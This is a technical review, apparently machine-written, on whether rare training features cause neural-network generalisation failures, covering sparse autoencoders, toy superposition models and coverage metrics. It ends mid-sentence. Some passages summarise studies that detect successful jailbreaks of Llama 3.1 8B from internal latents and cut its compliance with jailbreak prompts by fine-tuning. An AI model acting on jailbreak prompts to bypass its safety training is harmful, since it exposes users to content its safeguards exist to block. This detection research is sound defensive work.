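# Controlled experiments on whether under-represented internal features cause generalisation failures

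## The causal claim and the explanations it competes with

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers, using internal settings learned from training examples. It usually does well on new inputs that resemble those examples but can do much worse on others, a problem researchers call generalisation failure. One explanation is that the failing inputs depend on a property that was rare in the training data, so the network never learned a good internal representation of it. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because rare properties tend to differ from common ones in other ways too.

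In an invented example, a toxicity classifier, a model that flags harmful requests sent to a chatbot, is trained on 100,000 requests, twelve of which are about burglary. It misses 60% of harmful burglary requests but only 10% of harmful requests on other subjects. The shortage of burglary examples appears to be the cause. Testing this requires knowing what the classifier represents internally and how else burglary requests differ from the rest.

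### Features and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is about burglary", and researchers usually model it as a direction in that space: the more strongly the input shows the property, the further the point lies along the direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with cats, which all tend to score high on directions for furriness and pointed ears and so end up in the same region. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the assumption as a sum over the $n$ features of a layer:

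$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activation on input $x$, the number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly $x$ shows feature $i$, and the vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes that feature. In this picture, a feature is missing if its $\phi_i$ is zero.

Networks do not represent every feature as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from the weak version, that they represent some features this way. It lists counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle.

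Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions, so a second network has to propose them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite activations as a few active units out of many. In the form that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

where $x$ now stands for the activations themselves. The first equation is the encoder: it multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The entries of $z$ are the latents. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the latents, and each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

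$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total latent activity, so that most latents stay at zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty. There are far more latents than activations. For example, the SAE that Suresh and colleagues apply to the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 latents for 4,096 activations.

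A latent is only a candidate feature. People or other models name it by reading the texts that activate it, and the names can be wrong. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* suggests treating latents as tags on texts, and its method takes the tags from a "reader model" that may be unrelated to the model under study. One could use a burglary tag to count the burglary requests among the 100,000, but the count would describe the data without showing what the classifier learned from them.

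### Two meanings of "under-represented"

Calling a feature under-represented can mean that it is under-covered in the data or that it is weakly encoded in the trained model. Coverage is how many features from a chosen set a dataset activates, and how often it activates them. A feature with twelve occurrences in 100,000 has poor coverage. A weakly encoded feature has little or no internal representation in the network.

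A feature can be under-covered without being weakly encoded. A toxicity classifier is usually built from a general language model that was trained on text such as crime novels and police reports, so it could encode burglary well even if burglary is scarce in its own training set. In principle, a feature can also be well covered but weakly encoded. Every English request has some number of commas, but a classifier may not encode that number if it never helped with classification.

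So anyone making a claim about coverage needs to specify which training data they mean. For the toxicity classifier, it could be the 100,000 labelled requests or the far larger body of text the model was trained on first. An experimenter who alters only the labelled requests changes only the last stage of training.

### The causal chain

The claim under test is that a feature's rarity in training causes the network to encode it weakly, and that this weak encoding causes the network to fail on inputs that need the feature. Either causal link could hold without the other.

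The evidence for the first link is suggestive. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) examined factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital, and found a strong correlation between how often the two terms occurred together in pretraining text and whether the model represented the relation linearly. From this work, the survey by Lee and colleagues cites the linear representation for country and capital as a success and the lack of one for company and chief executive as a failure. However, the study did not vary these frequencies experimentally. The company relation is rarer, but it is also less stable, because chief executives change more often than capitals, and a model might struggle to represent it at any frequency.

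*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison for the second link. The experimenters took a network already trained on an arithmetic task in base 8, froze its encoder (the part that turns the input into an internal representation) and trained a new decoder on top to produce answers. With 1,000 training integers, the new decoder reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% for a decoder trained on a frozen encoder with random weights. Both decoders were trained on the same integers, so the difference came from the representation. The gap closed with a large training set, which suggests that enough data can make up for a poor representation. The experiment replaced the whole encoder, however, so it can't isolate the effect of any one feature inside it.

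Some work relates coverage to performance without examining the encoding that links them. *Less is Enough* (2026), for example, reports better toxicity detection after synthesising data for missing SAE features.

### What else could explain the failure

Suppose whoever assembled the 100,000 requests searched for insults and threats. Burglary requests are often polite ("What is the quietest way to open a sash window from outside?"), so the search would find few of them. Politeness also hides the harm, which makes these requests harder to classify and leads human labellers to mark some of them as safe. Politeness would then reduce the number of training examples and raise the error rate, so the two would be correlated even if the number of examples had no effect on the errors.

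A variable that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect is a confounder. Difficulty and variety are both candidates. A request for help with a burglary may be phrased as a locksmith's question, a scene for a novel or an enquiry about alarm systems, so twelve examples capture less of the range of burglary requests than twelve death threats capture of the range of death threats. Bad labels do harm twice, since a mislabelled test request can also make a correct answer look like a miss.

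An intervention removes the confounder because the experimenter sets the number of burglary requests in the training set, so politeness no longer affects it. The experimenter might include twelve in one run and 1,200 in another, keeping their style, their labelling and the test requests the same. If the classifier trained on 1,200 misses fewer burglary requests, the improvement was caused by the extra examples or by something else that the experimenter changed along with them, such as the total size of the dataset.

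Even then, the intermediate step in the causal chain is untested. The extra requests may have given the classifier a better internal representation of burglary, or they may equally have taught its final layer to use a representation it already had. In the first case the representation is a mediator, an intermediate variable through which the cause produces its effect. Testing for mediation requires a different intervention, either changing the representation while holding the training data fixed or changing the data while holding the representation fixed.

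A classifier can encode a feature well and still not use it. If nearly every harmful request in training contained abusive language, the classifier can score well by detecting abusive language, and will then pass a polite request for help with a burglary even if it encodes the harmful intent. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced failures of this general sort in Tülu 3, an open language model whose developers published its training data. The causes included an unnoticed correlation in a dataset and a narrow set of examples standing in for a broad concept. On this explanation, weak encoding is not the cause, but low frequency may still be to blame and more data may still be the cure, because a few hundred polite burglary requests would have made abusive language a less reliable sign of harm.

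*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) offers a competing explanation that does not require any feature to be missing. If a model behaves like a mixture of policies, each suited to different conditions, further training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. For example, the classifier might have a strict standard and a lax one, and apply the lax one when the wording is courteous. The paper uses deliberately artificial constructions to show that such failures can happen, and it does not estimate how often they do.

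Finally, the SAE may have missed a feature that the classifier has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, and its apparent absence calls for at least as much care. The lack of a burglary latent in an SAE is weak evidence that the classifier has no burglary feature, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* both report failures to recover known features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), simple classifiers trained directly on the activations also outperformed SAE latents within a domain.

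The researcher may also have looked for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the network identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters instead tested whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at the best layer rose to 99%. The network had encoded the board well, but in terms of the player to move and the opponent rather than black and white. Similarly, a classifier might have no direction for burglary but a strong one for entering places without permission.

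### Two studies that predict failure from the inside

Internal measurements may predict where a network will fail without identifying the cause. Two studies from 2026 show how well such measurements predict failures.

Suresh and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked with typing errors. They trained a small language model of 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple machine-written stories with essentially no misspellings, and then fed it stories in which a chosen share of the words contained a typo. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents fired in the model's sixth layer than on clean text. They combined this effect with reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

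$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The constant $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ fires. The logarithm is large when $p_i$ is small, so an input scores high if the SAE reconstructs its activations poorly or if the input activates latents that rarely fire.

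The score separated altered stories from clean ones with an AUC of 0.815 when 20% of the words had typos and 0.999 at 80%. (An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.) A standard alternative, the entropy of the model's predictions, reached 0.573 and 0.784. These figures measure how well the score detects typos, not how well it identifies the inputs that the model gets wrong. The closest result on that question comes from jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. A detector using only the number of additional latents that fired distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B with 67.8% accuracy. Always predicting failure would have been 54% accurate, since 54% of the prompts had failed.

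Typos in only 5% of the words in the questions lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active latents rose with the typo rate, but the typo rate drives both changes. Misspelt words are unfamiliar and also carry less information, and the study didn't separate these effects by varying how many typos the models had seen in pretraining. It also measured extra active latents, whereas the causal chain involves a feature that the model lacks.

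Suresh and colleagues went beyond prediction by fine-tuning Llama to move its latents on error-ridden speech transcripts towards their values on the clean originals. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 49.45% to 58.33%. The same fine-tuning also raised the share on clean text, where there was no shift to repair, from 59.97% to 67.88%, so most of the gain could be a general improvement at answering this kind of question. The effect looks more specific in the jailbreak version, where the model complied with 7% of held-out prompts, down from 46%, and its MMLU score barely moved. Still, the training pushed a whole profile of latents towards an average, which makes it impossible to identify a single feature whose weakness caused the failures.

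Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, dispense with individual features and measure the shape of the representation. They take an image classifier's activations just before its final layer and treat the points belonging to one class as a cloud. Effective dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, roughly counts the directions in which a cloud varies, with extra weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. Utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network squeezes its clouds without making them easier to separate. Together with the clouds' relative radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ and the number of classes $P$, these fix how many dimensions the network needs to keep the classes apart:

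$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

By this formula, a low dimension helps on the familiar classes. Chou and colleagues trained many networks on the ten image classes of CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted a new linear classifier to each for classes the networks had not been trained on. But on these new classes, lower dimension and lower utility predicted lower accuracy.

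They then used the two measures to forecast, for 20 published architectures, whether the older or newer set of weights would transfer better to nine other image collections. The measures produced a forecast in 126 comparisons, and 92 of those forecasts (73%) were right. Choosing the weights with the higher accuracy on the original task was right 37.22% of the time, but that figure matches 67 out of all 180 possible comparisons, so the two percentages may not cover the same set. For one large vision transformer, only one forecast in nine was right. For corrupted images of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern did not hold.

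Chou and colleagues read low dimension and utility as signs that a network relies on a small set of shortcut features, such as grass in the background of pictures of cows. They leave causal mechanisms, which their design cannot establish, to future work. Every network in the CIFAR-10 experiments saw the same training images, so feature frequency was constant while performance on new classes varied widely. The differences came from the random seed and from settings such as the learning rate, and the learning rate can affect the geometry and the transfer accuracy separately. Untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly, so raising the dimension alone cannot be enough to make a network generalise.

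## Toy models with set feature frequencies: when a rare feature is dropped

In a toy model, the experimenter invents the features and can easily change how often one occurs while leaving everything else alone. This is hard with real datasets, which don't come with a list of their features and frequencies. Each invented feature is one number in the input, and the experimenter chooses how often that number is non-zero. The experimenter can also read the network's feature directions directly from its weights, without an SAE. Invented features have no polite wording or labelling errors, which removes the confounders of the burglary example. The remaining question is whether a network that lacks the capacity for all the features in its data leaves out the rare ones.

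### The model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the model that later studies took over. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Feature $i$ is zero with probability $1-p_i$ and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $p_i$ is its firing probability, the chance that it is active in a given input. The network compresses the $n$ values into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore them:

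$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. To restore the feature, the network measures how far $h$ lies along that same direction, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

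where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. Real tasks need some features more than others, and the importance weights imitate this.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If there are more features than that, the network must either drop some or let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings of features that overlap with it change too. If two directions point partly away from each other, the false reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, leaving no error. If they point partly the same way, the false reading is positive and the output shows a feature that isn't there. A negative bias can cancel a small false reading, but it also shrinks the true ones.

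Two numbers show what became of a feature after training. The length of its column, $\lVert W_i\rVert$, is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if the network drops it. The feature's dimensionality estimates how much of a dimension it has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is the column rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. Two features that point in opposite directions (an antipodal pair) score 1/2 each. Five features in a regular pentagon score 2/5 each, and a dropped feature scores 0.

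It is best to check both dimensionality and column length. If two features always occur together, the network may store their sum and give both the same direction. Each then has a dimensionality of 1/2, the same as in an antipodal pair, although the network can distinguish antipodal features on most inputs and can't distinguish merged features at all. Column length can be used to identify merged features because theirs is about 0.71 instead of 1.

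A low dimensionality is also ambiguous. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, replicated the toy model as a testbed for SAE latents. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each active in 1% of inputs, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08. The dimensionality was low because each feature overlapped slightly with many others, not because the network had dropped them, and their columns were longer than 1. Bal also warns that dimensionality can't detect a tiny column, and gives an example in which a column about a millionth of the normal length scores exactly 1. This happens because the paper's formula omits the rescaling of $W_i$. Under the definition above, the same column scores practically zero.

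### The price of dropping and the price of storing

If a feature's column is zero, the network's output for it is the same number $c$ on every input. The feature's average value is $p/2$ and the average of its square is $p/3$, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p}{3} - pc + c^2$$

The best choice is $c = p/2$, which makes the cost of dropping the feature

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Dropping a feature that fires on a tenth of inputs gives an error of 0.031, and dropping one that fires on a hundredth gives 0.0033. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, derive the same error for any distribution of feature values. They add that trained networks usually output zero for a dropped feature instead of its average, which raises the error by only $p^2/4$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which the feature fires.

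On these figures alone, a network that can't store every feature should drop the rare one, because that adds about a ninth as much to the loss as dropping the common one. However, storing a rare feature also adds less to the loss than storing a common one.

Suppose feature $i$, which fires with probability $p$, has a dimension to itself, and the network adds feature $j$, which fires with probability $q$, in the opposite direction. Then $h = x_i - x_j$. If only one of the two is active, the sign of $h$ shows which one, and the network restores both values exactly. Errors arise only if both are active, which happens with probability $pq$ when the features are independent. The network then outputs the difference for the larger value and zero for the smaller, so it is wrong about each feature by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 averages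 1/6, and there are two errors of that size, so the interference costs

$$pq \times 2 \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{pq}{3}$$

| Firing probability of the added feature | Firing probability of its partner | Cost of dropping it | Cost of storing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.00033 |

In every row, storing the feature gives at most one ninth of the loss from dropping it. The added feature's frequency $q$ almost cancels out of the comparison because it multiplies both losses. Storing gives the lower loss whenever the partner's frequency $p$ is below $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}q$, so even a feature that fires once in a million inputs is worth storing opposite a partner that fires on half of them.

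In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a simpler version in which each of the two features is either 0 or 1. They caution that a researcher who relied on a linear readout could wrongly conclude that the network had encoded both features weakly. The network's own ReLU readout recovers nearly all of each feature's variance when the features are rare (about 99% at $p = 0.01$), but a linear readout fitted to the same activations recovers exactly half, however rare the features are.

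Antipodal pairs run out eventually, since $m$ dimensions hold only $2m$ features in this way. Any further feature has to point partly in the same direction as some of the others. Suppose its neighbours all fire with probability $p$, and let $C$ be the sum of its squared overlaps with those that point partly the same way. The calculation is simplest if all columns have length 1, all biases are zero and inputs contain at most one active feature. The neighbours then cause false readings of the new feature, at a cost of $Cp/3$, and the new feature causes false readings of its neighbours, at a cost of $Cq/3$. Dropping it would cost $q/3$. Storing it therefore pays only if

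$$q > C\,(p + q)$$

Rarity now makes a feature less worth storing, because its neighbours produce false readings at their own rate, $p$, while the benefit of storing it depends on how often it occurs, $q$. If $C$ is 0.1, the network does better to drop any feature that is more than nine times rarer than its neighbours. Making every feature rarer by the same factor does not change the condition for dropping one.

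Importance enters the sum in the same way as frequency. A feature that fires as often as its neighbours but has a tenth of their importance meets the same condition as an equally important feature that fires a tenth as often. This equivalence holds only as far as the simplifications behind it do, but it makes experiments on importance a reasonable guide to the effects of unequal frequencies.

### Rare features and relatively rare features

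In most of their 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave every feature the same firing probability and varied only importance, so those experiments do not show that networks drop rare features.

One of these experiments put five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all the features were active on every input, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was active on 20% of inputs, the network stored four, as two antipodal pairs, and dropped only the least important. At 10%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The network therefore stored more features when all of them were rarer, consistent with the table above, and the ones it dropped were the least important.

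Bal found a similarly sharp division at a larger scale, with 32 features in eight dimensions. Each feature fired on 5% of inputs and was 10% less important than the one before. The network represented 22 well and dropped the ten least important, whose columns shrank to almost nothing. The most important dropped feature was about a tenth as important as the top one. Frequency didn't affect which features were dropped, because it was the same for all 32.

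Elhage and colleagues ran one experiment that directly tested the effect of rarity. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, which the network stored as a regular pentagon. They then varied the frequency of one feature. The other four moved away from it when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed abruptly to one in which the other four formed two antipodal pairs and the rare feature's column was zero.

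The condition derived above roughly explains why. In a regular pentagon, each feature points partly the same way as two others, and the squared overlaps add up to 0.19. On that basis alone, the network should drop the fifth feature once it is about 4.2 times rarer than its neighbours. The real threshold is lower, partly because removing the fifth feature also helps the other four. They then form two antipodal pairs at right angles, so a feature that fires alone no longer causes false readings in the others.

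The threshold of 2.5 describes the best available solution, which a single training run may not find. Gradient descent had trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so the experimenters fitted each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Two identical networks trained on identical data could differ in whether they store a feature near the threshold, and an experimenter who trains only one network at each frequency could mistake that difference for an effect of frequency.

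We therefore can't predict much about whether the burglary classifier will store a feature that appears twelve times in 100,000 without knowing how common the competing features are. If most of them also appear about a dozen times, limited capacity doesn't make the network especially likely to drop burglary.

### Unequal frequencies across a whole dataset

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, gave the toy model's features the same kind of distribution. They set all importances equal and made the firing probability of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, so frequencies fall faster when $\alpha$ is larger. With 1,000 features, $\alpha = 1$ and an average of one active feature per input, the most common feature fires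 on about 13% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.013%.

Whether the networks dropped the rare features depended on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With enough weight decay, a network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mainly the most common ones. When Liu and colleagues kept the data and width the same but reversed the setting, so that it pushed each column towards length 1, the network stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions. Training settings can therefore determine whether a network drops any features at all, although frequency helps to determine which ones it drops.

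The two regimes also fail differently. In the dropping regime, almost all of the error came from features the network had not stored, and it closely matched the prediction

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} p_i$$

(The factor is 4/3 because active values in this version run from 0 to 2.) The measured error was slightly higher because the networks did not keep exactly the most frequent features. In the overlapping regime, the error came from interference and fell in inverse proportion to the width, almost regardless of how the frequencies were distributed, as long as the distribution was not too steep.

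This difference can be used to test which regime real language models are in. Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined the output layers of four families of open models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The token directions overlapped as expected in the second regime. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in inverse proportion to the width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. If this reading is right, these models do not drop rare tokens from the output layer. In toy networks in that regime, rarer features tended to have shorter columns and larger overlaps, so they were encoded more weakly. However, tokens are only a stand-in for features, and a network may treat a concept such as burglary differently. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical match with real models but consider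 its mechanism unsettled.

In a September 2026 paper that shares two authors with the study by Liu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues asked how wide a network must be to store every feature. They used 10,000 equally important features and no weight decay, and at first gave all the features the same frequency. Narrow networks still split the features into two groups, one with columns of ordinary length and one with columns of near-zero length. Rarity could not explain which features the network dropped, since they were all statistically identical, so the fact that a network dropped a feature does not show that the feature was rare.

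As the width grew, the networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored all of them. An approximate calculation shows where that point lies. Let $E$ be the average number of active features per input and $\rho$ the fraction of features that the network stores. With values between 0 and 2, a dropped feature costs about $\tfrac{4}{3}E/n$. A stored feature costs less, but the noise in its reading grows with the number of other features in storage. The average error per feature is then approximately

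$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{4E}{3n} \;+\; \rho^2\,\frac{2E^2}{3nm}\log\frac{n}{E}$$

The first term falls as $\rho$ rises and the second term grows. Their sum is smallest at

$$\rho = \frac{m}{E\log(n/E)}$$

so the network stores everything once $m$ reaches about $E\log(n/E)$. With 50 active features per input, this formula gives a width of 265 for 10,000 features. It is exact only in the limit of very large networks with very sparse inputs, and Guo and colleagues place their trained networks in the full-storage phase from a width of 350. The critical width depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and only weakly on how many exist.

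They then made the frequencies mildly unequal. In one set of runs, $p_i$ was proportional to $1/i^{0.2}$, so the most common feature fired about six times as often as the rarest. Networks below the critical width were more likely to store the common features. The theory idealises this by assuming that a growing network adds features one at a time, from the most common to the rarest. The critical width rose as the frequencies became more unequal. They kept the average number of active features fixed, so the rise came from the inequality itself. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the clearest support for the claim that relative rarity causes a network to drop features.

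The clean split between stored and dropped features disappears when frequencies are very unequal. With $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^2$, column length varied smoothly from common features to rare ones. Guo and colleagues find that the split holds for exponents up to about 1, and Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to 1 for tokens. Natural language may therefore be near the limit beyond which features can't be clearly classed as stored or dropped.

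Column length is also a poor measure of how well a network stores a feature, as opposed to whether it stores it. Among the stored features in Guo and colleagues' networks, the more common ones had slightly shorter columns because they shared less of the space with other features and needed less correction for noise. In Liu and colleagues' overlapping regime, however, the common features had longer columns.

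### Dropped or learned late

A short column can also mean that training stopped too soon. Consider the simplest case, in which a feature has a dimension to itself and a bias of zero. If $w$ is the length of its column, the network stores $wx$ and outputs $w^2x$. The expected squared error is

$$L = \frac{p}{3}\,(1-w^2)^2$$

Gradient descent changes $w$ in proportion to the slope of the loss, with the sign reversed, so

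$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{4p}{3}\,w\,(1-w^2)$$

where $t$ is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Solving this equation gives the time that the column takes to grow from length $w_0$ to length $w_1$:

$$t = \frac{3}{8p}\,\ln\frac{w_1^2\,(1-w_0^2)}{w_0^2\,(1-w_1^2)}$$

Since $p$ appears only in front of the logarithm, learning time is proportional to $1/p$. The column's length takes about 23 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.9 if the feature fires on a tenth of inputs, and about 227 if it fires on a hundredth. In both cases the length ends up at 1, so here a rare feature is learned later but not dropped.

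Weight decay changes this result. If it shrinks the column at a rate $\lambda$, the equation gains a term $-\lambda w$, and the column settles at

$$w^2 = 1 - \frac{3\lambda}{4p}$$

or at zero when the right-hand side is negative. A feature with $p$ below $\tfrac{3}{4}\lambda$ then never takes hold, even though no other feature competes for its dimension. In this case absolute rarity is enough. The calculation also suggests why weight decay mattered so much in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The exact threshold does not carry over to their networks, because they trained with a variant of Adam, a method that rescales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradient. For the same reason, networks trained with Adam need not follow the $1/p$ law exactly.

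Bal discovered late learning by accident. In one set of runs, the model had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so none needed to overlap. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still counted as superposed when each fired on 5% of inputs, and about 82% when each fired on 1%. Bal suspected that training had been too short and reran these cases for 8,000 steps. Every feature then had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero, which showed that the earlier overlap came from incomplete training rather than a shortage of dimensions.

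The derivation above covers only the length of a column, but the same reasoning applies to overlaps. When all features are equally rare, almost every nonzero input has only one active feature. The loss and all its gradients are then roughly proportional to $p$, including the gradients that push overlapping directions apart.

The two explanations call for different remedies. More training at the same width should make a feature's column grow if the network is late in learning it, but should change nothing if the network has dropped the feature for lack of room. In that case, a wider layer should help. Guo and colleagues have good evidence that their networks dropped features. Every column started at length 1, so training removed some directions that were there from the start, and extending the runs from 30,000 steps to 50,000 did not change the results.

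An experiment that only compares 12 burglary requests with 1,200 can't tell the two problems apart, because the larger number would help with either. Extra training is also harder to interpret on a fixed dataset than in a toy model, because the network would see the same 12 requests again and might memorise them.

In an older experiment, described in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on many parity problems at once. Each input named a subtask and supplied a string of bits, and the network had to determine whether the few bits assigned to that subtask contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks were about equally hard because each used the same number of bits, but their frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned the frequent subtasks first, usually with a sudden drop in error on each.

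Because difficulty was roughly constant, this ordering is better evidence for an effect of frequency than the burglary classifier could provide. However, the results measure only performance, so they do not show whether a network that failed a rare subtask did not represent the relevant bits or represented them but could not yet combine them.

### What the toy models leave out

Data are unlimited in these experiments. Guo and colleagues drew 10,000 new inputs at each of 30,000 steps, so even the rarest feature appeared about 240,000 times in the runs with mildly unequal frequencies and ten active features per input. The network had ample opportunity to learn that feature but lacked room for it. A classifier trained on twelve burglary requests may have plenty of room and still fail, because twelve examples are too few to establish what burglary requests have in common. The experiments don't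 test that kind of scarcity, which may be more common in practice.

The network's only task is to reconstruct the value of each feature, so the second half of the causal chain, from a dropped feature to a failure, is true by definition. A classifier, by contrast, may store a feature and ignore it, or encode it weakly and still answer perfectly. Reconstruction also rewards storing any feature that varies, whereas classification rewards storing only those that help to predict the label. The importance weights imitate this difference, but the experimenter has to choose them, and nobody knows the right weight for a feature such as burglary in a real training set. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the errors in these models are not failures on a new kind of input.

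Most of the experiments make the features independent, which real features rarely are. Elhage and colleagues also tested some features that were not independent, all firing equally often. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Features that always occurred together were at right angles if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side or merged. In a test with three such pairs in two dimensions, the network kept all six features separate when each fired on less than about 5% of inputs. It merged more of the pairs as the frequency rose, and by about 25% it had merged all three.

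This matters for the burglary classifier because burglary requests are usually polite. The classifier might store one direction for the combination, so that burglary is neither dropped nor properly represented. Adding more polite burglary requests would make burglary more frequent but leave the correlation in place. Training on blunt burglary requests, or on polite requests about something else, would favour separating burglary from politeness. Guo and colleagues studied a different kind of correlation, in which some inputs contain many active features and others few, and found that the critical width rose as this variation increased. They varied correlation and frequency separately, so it remains unclear how a network treats a rare feature that is correlated with a common one.

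Hierarchy is a special case of correlation. Every burglary request is also a request about crime, so a network that stores only the broader feature still has some information about the narrower one. Suppose crime is active on 2% of inputs and burglary on half of those. If the network drops burglary and has no information about crime, the loss is 0.0033, as before. If it represents when crime is active, it can output burglary's average value on those inputs and zero elsewhere, which reduces the loss to about 0.0021. Dropping a subtype of a broader feature may therefore add less loss than the subtype's frequency suggests. Subtypes are also where a network could easily do well on average but badly on a particular kind of input.

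Storing features takes fewer dimensions than computing them. In the toy model, the input already contains the features, but a language model has to work out from the words that a request concerns burglary. Shi and colleagues report a theoretical result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of yes-or-no tasks. A layer can store the answers in a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, but a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in such a family needs a width that grows roughly with the square root of that number. A layer could therefore have enough dimensions to store a rare feature while the network lacks the capacity to compute it. The critical width of Guo and colleagues concerns only storage, so it would not detect this problem.

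## Measuring which features a dataset and a model lack

Outside toy models, an experimenter has to estimate which features a dataset contains and how often each occurs, usually with an SAE trained on a language model's activations. The estimate depends on the SAE having a reliable latent for each feature, and latents are least reliable for rare features.

### How a coverage measurement works

*Less is Enough* gives a complete recipe. It starts from a reference corpus, a large collection of texts from the domain the model is meant to handle. A language model reads each text, and the SAE converts its activations at every token into latents, so a text of 200 tokens yields 200 values for each latent. The recipe keeps only the highest value, a step called max pooling:

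$$g_i(x) = \max_t z_i(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of text $x$, and $z_i(x_t)$ is the value of latent $i$ at that token. A latent is active in a text if $g_i(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and a dataset covers a latent if the latent is active in at least one of the dataset's texts.

Most latents are irrelevant to any given task. To find the relevant ones, another language model reads the ten passages that activate each latent most strongly and judges whether they bear on the task. In the paper's toxicity experiment, one latent responded to questions about robbery and burglary and passed this check. Another responded to the word "According" and failed it. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of relevant latents active in the reference corpus and $F_{\text{data}}$ the set active in the dataset, then coverage is

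$$C = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

The missing features are those in $F_{\text{ref}}$ but not in $F_{\text{data}}$. As written, the formula also counts relevant latents that the dataset activates but the reference corpus never does, which can hide missing features. A safer numerator would count only latents in both sets.

Suppose an SAE has five relevant latents for the toxicity classifier, with these highest activations:

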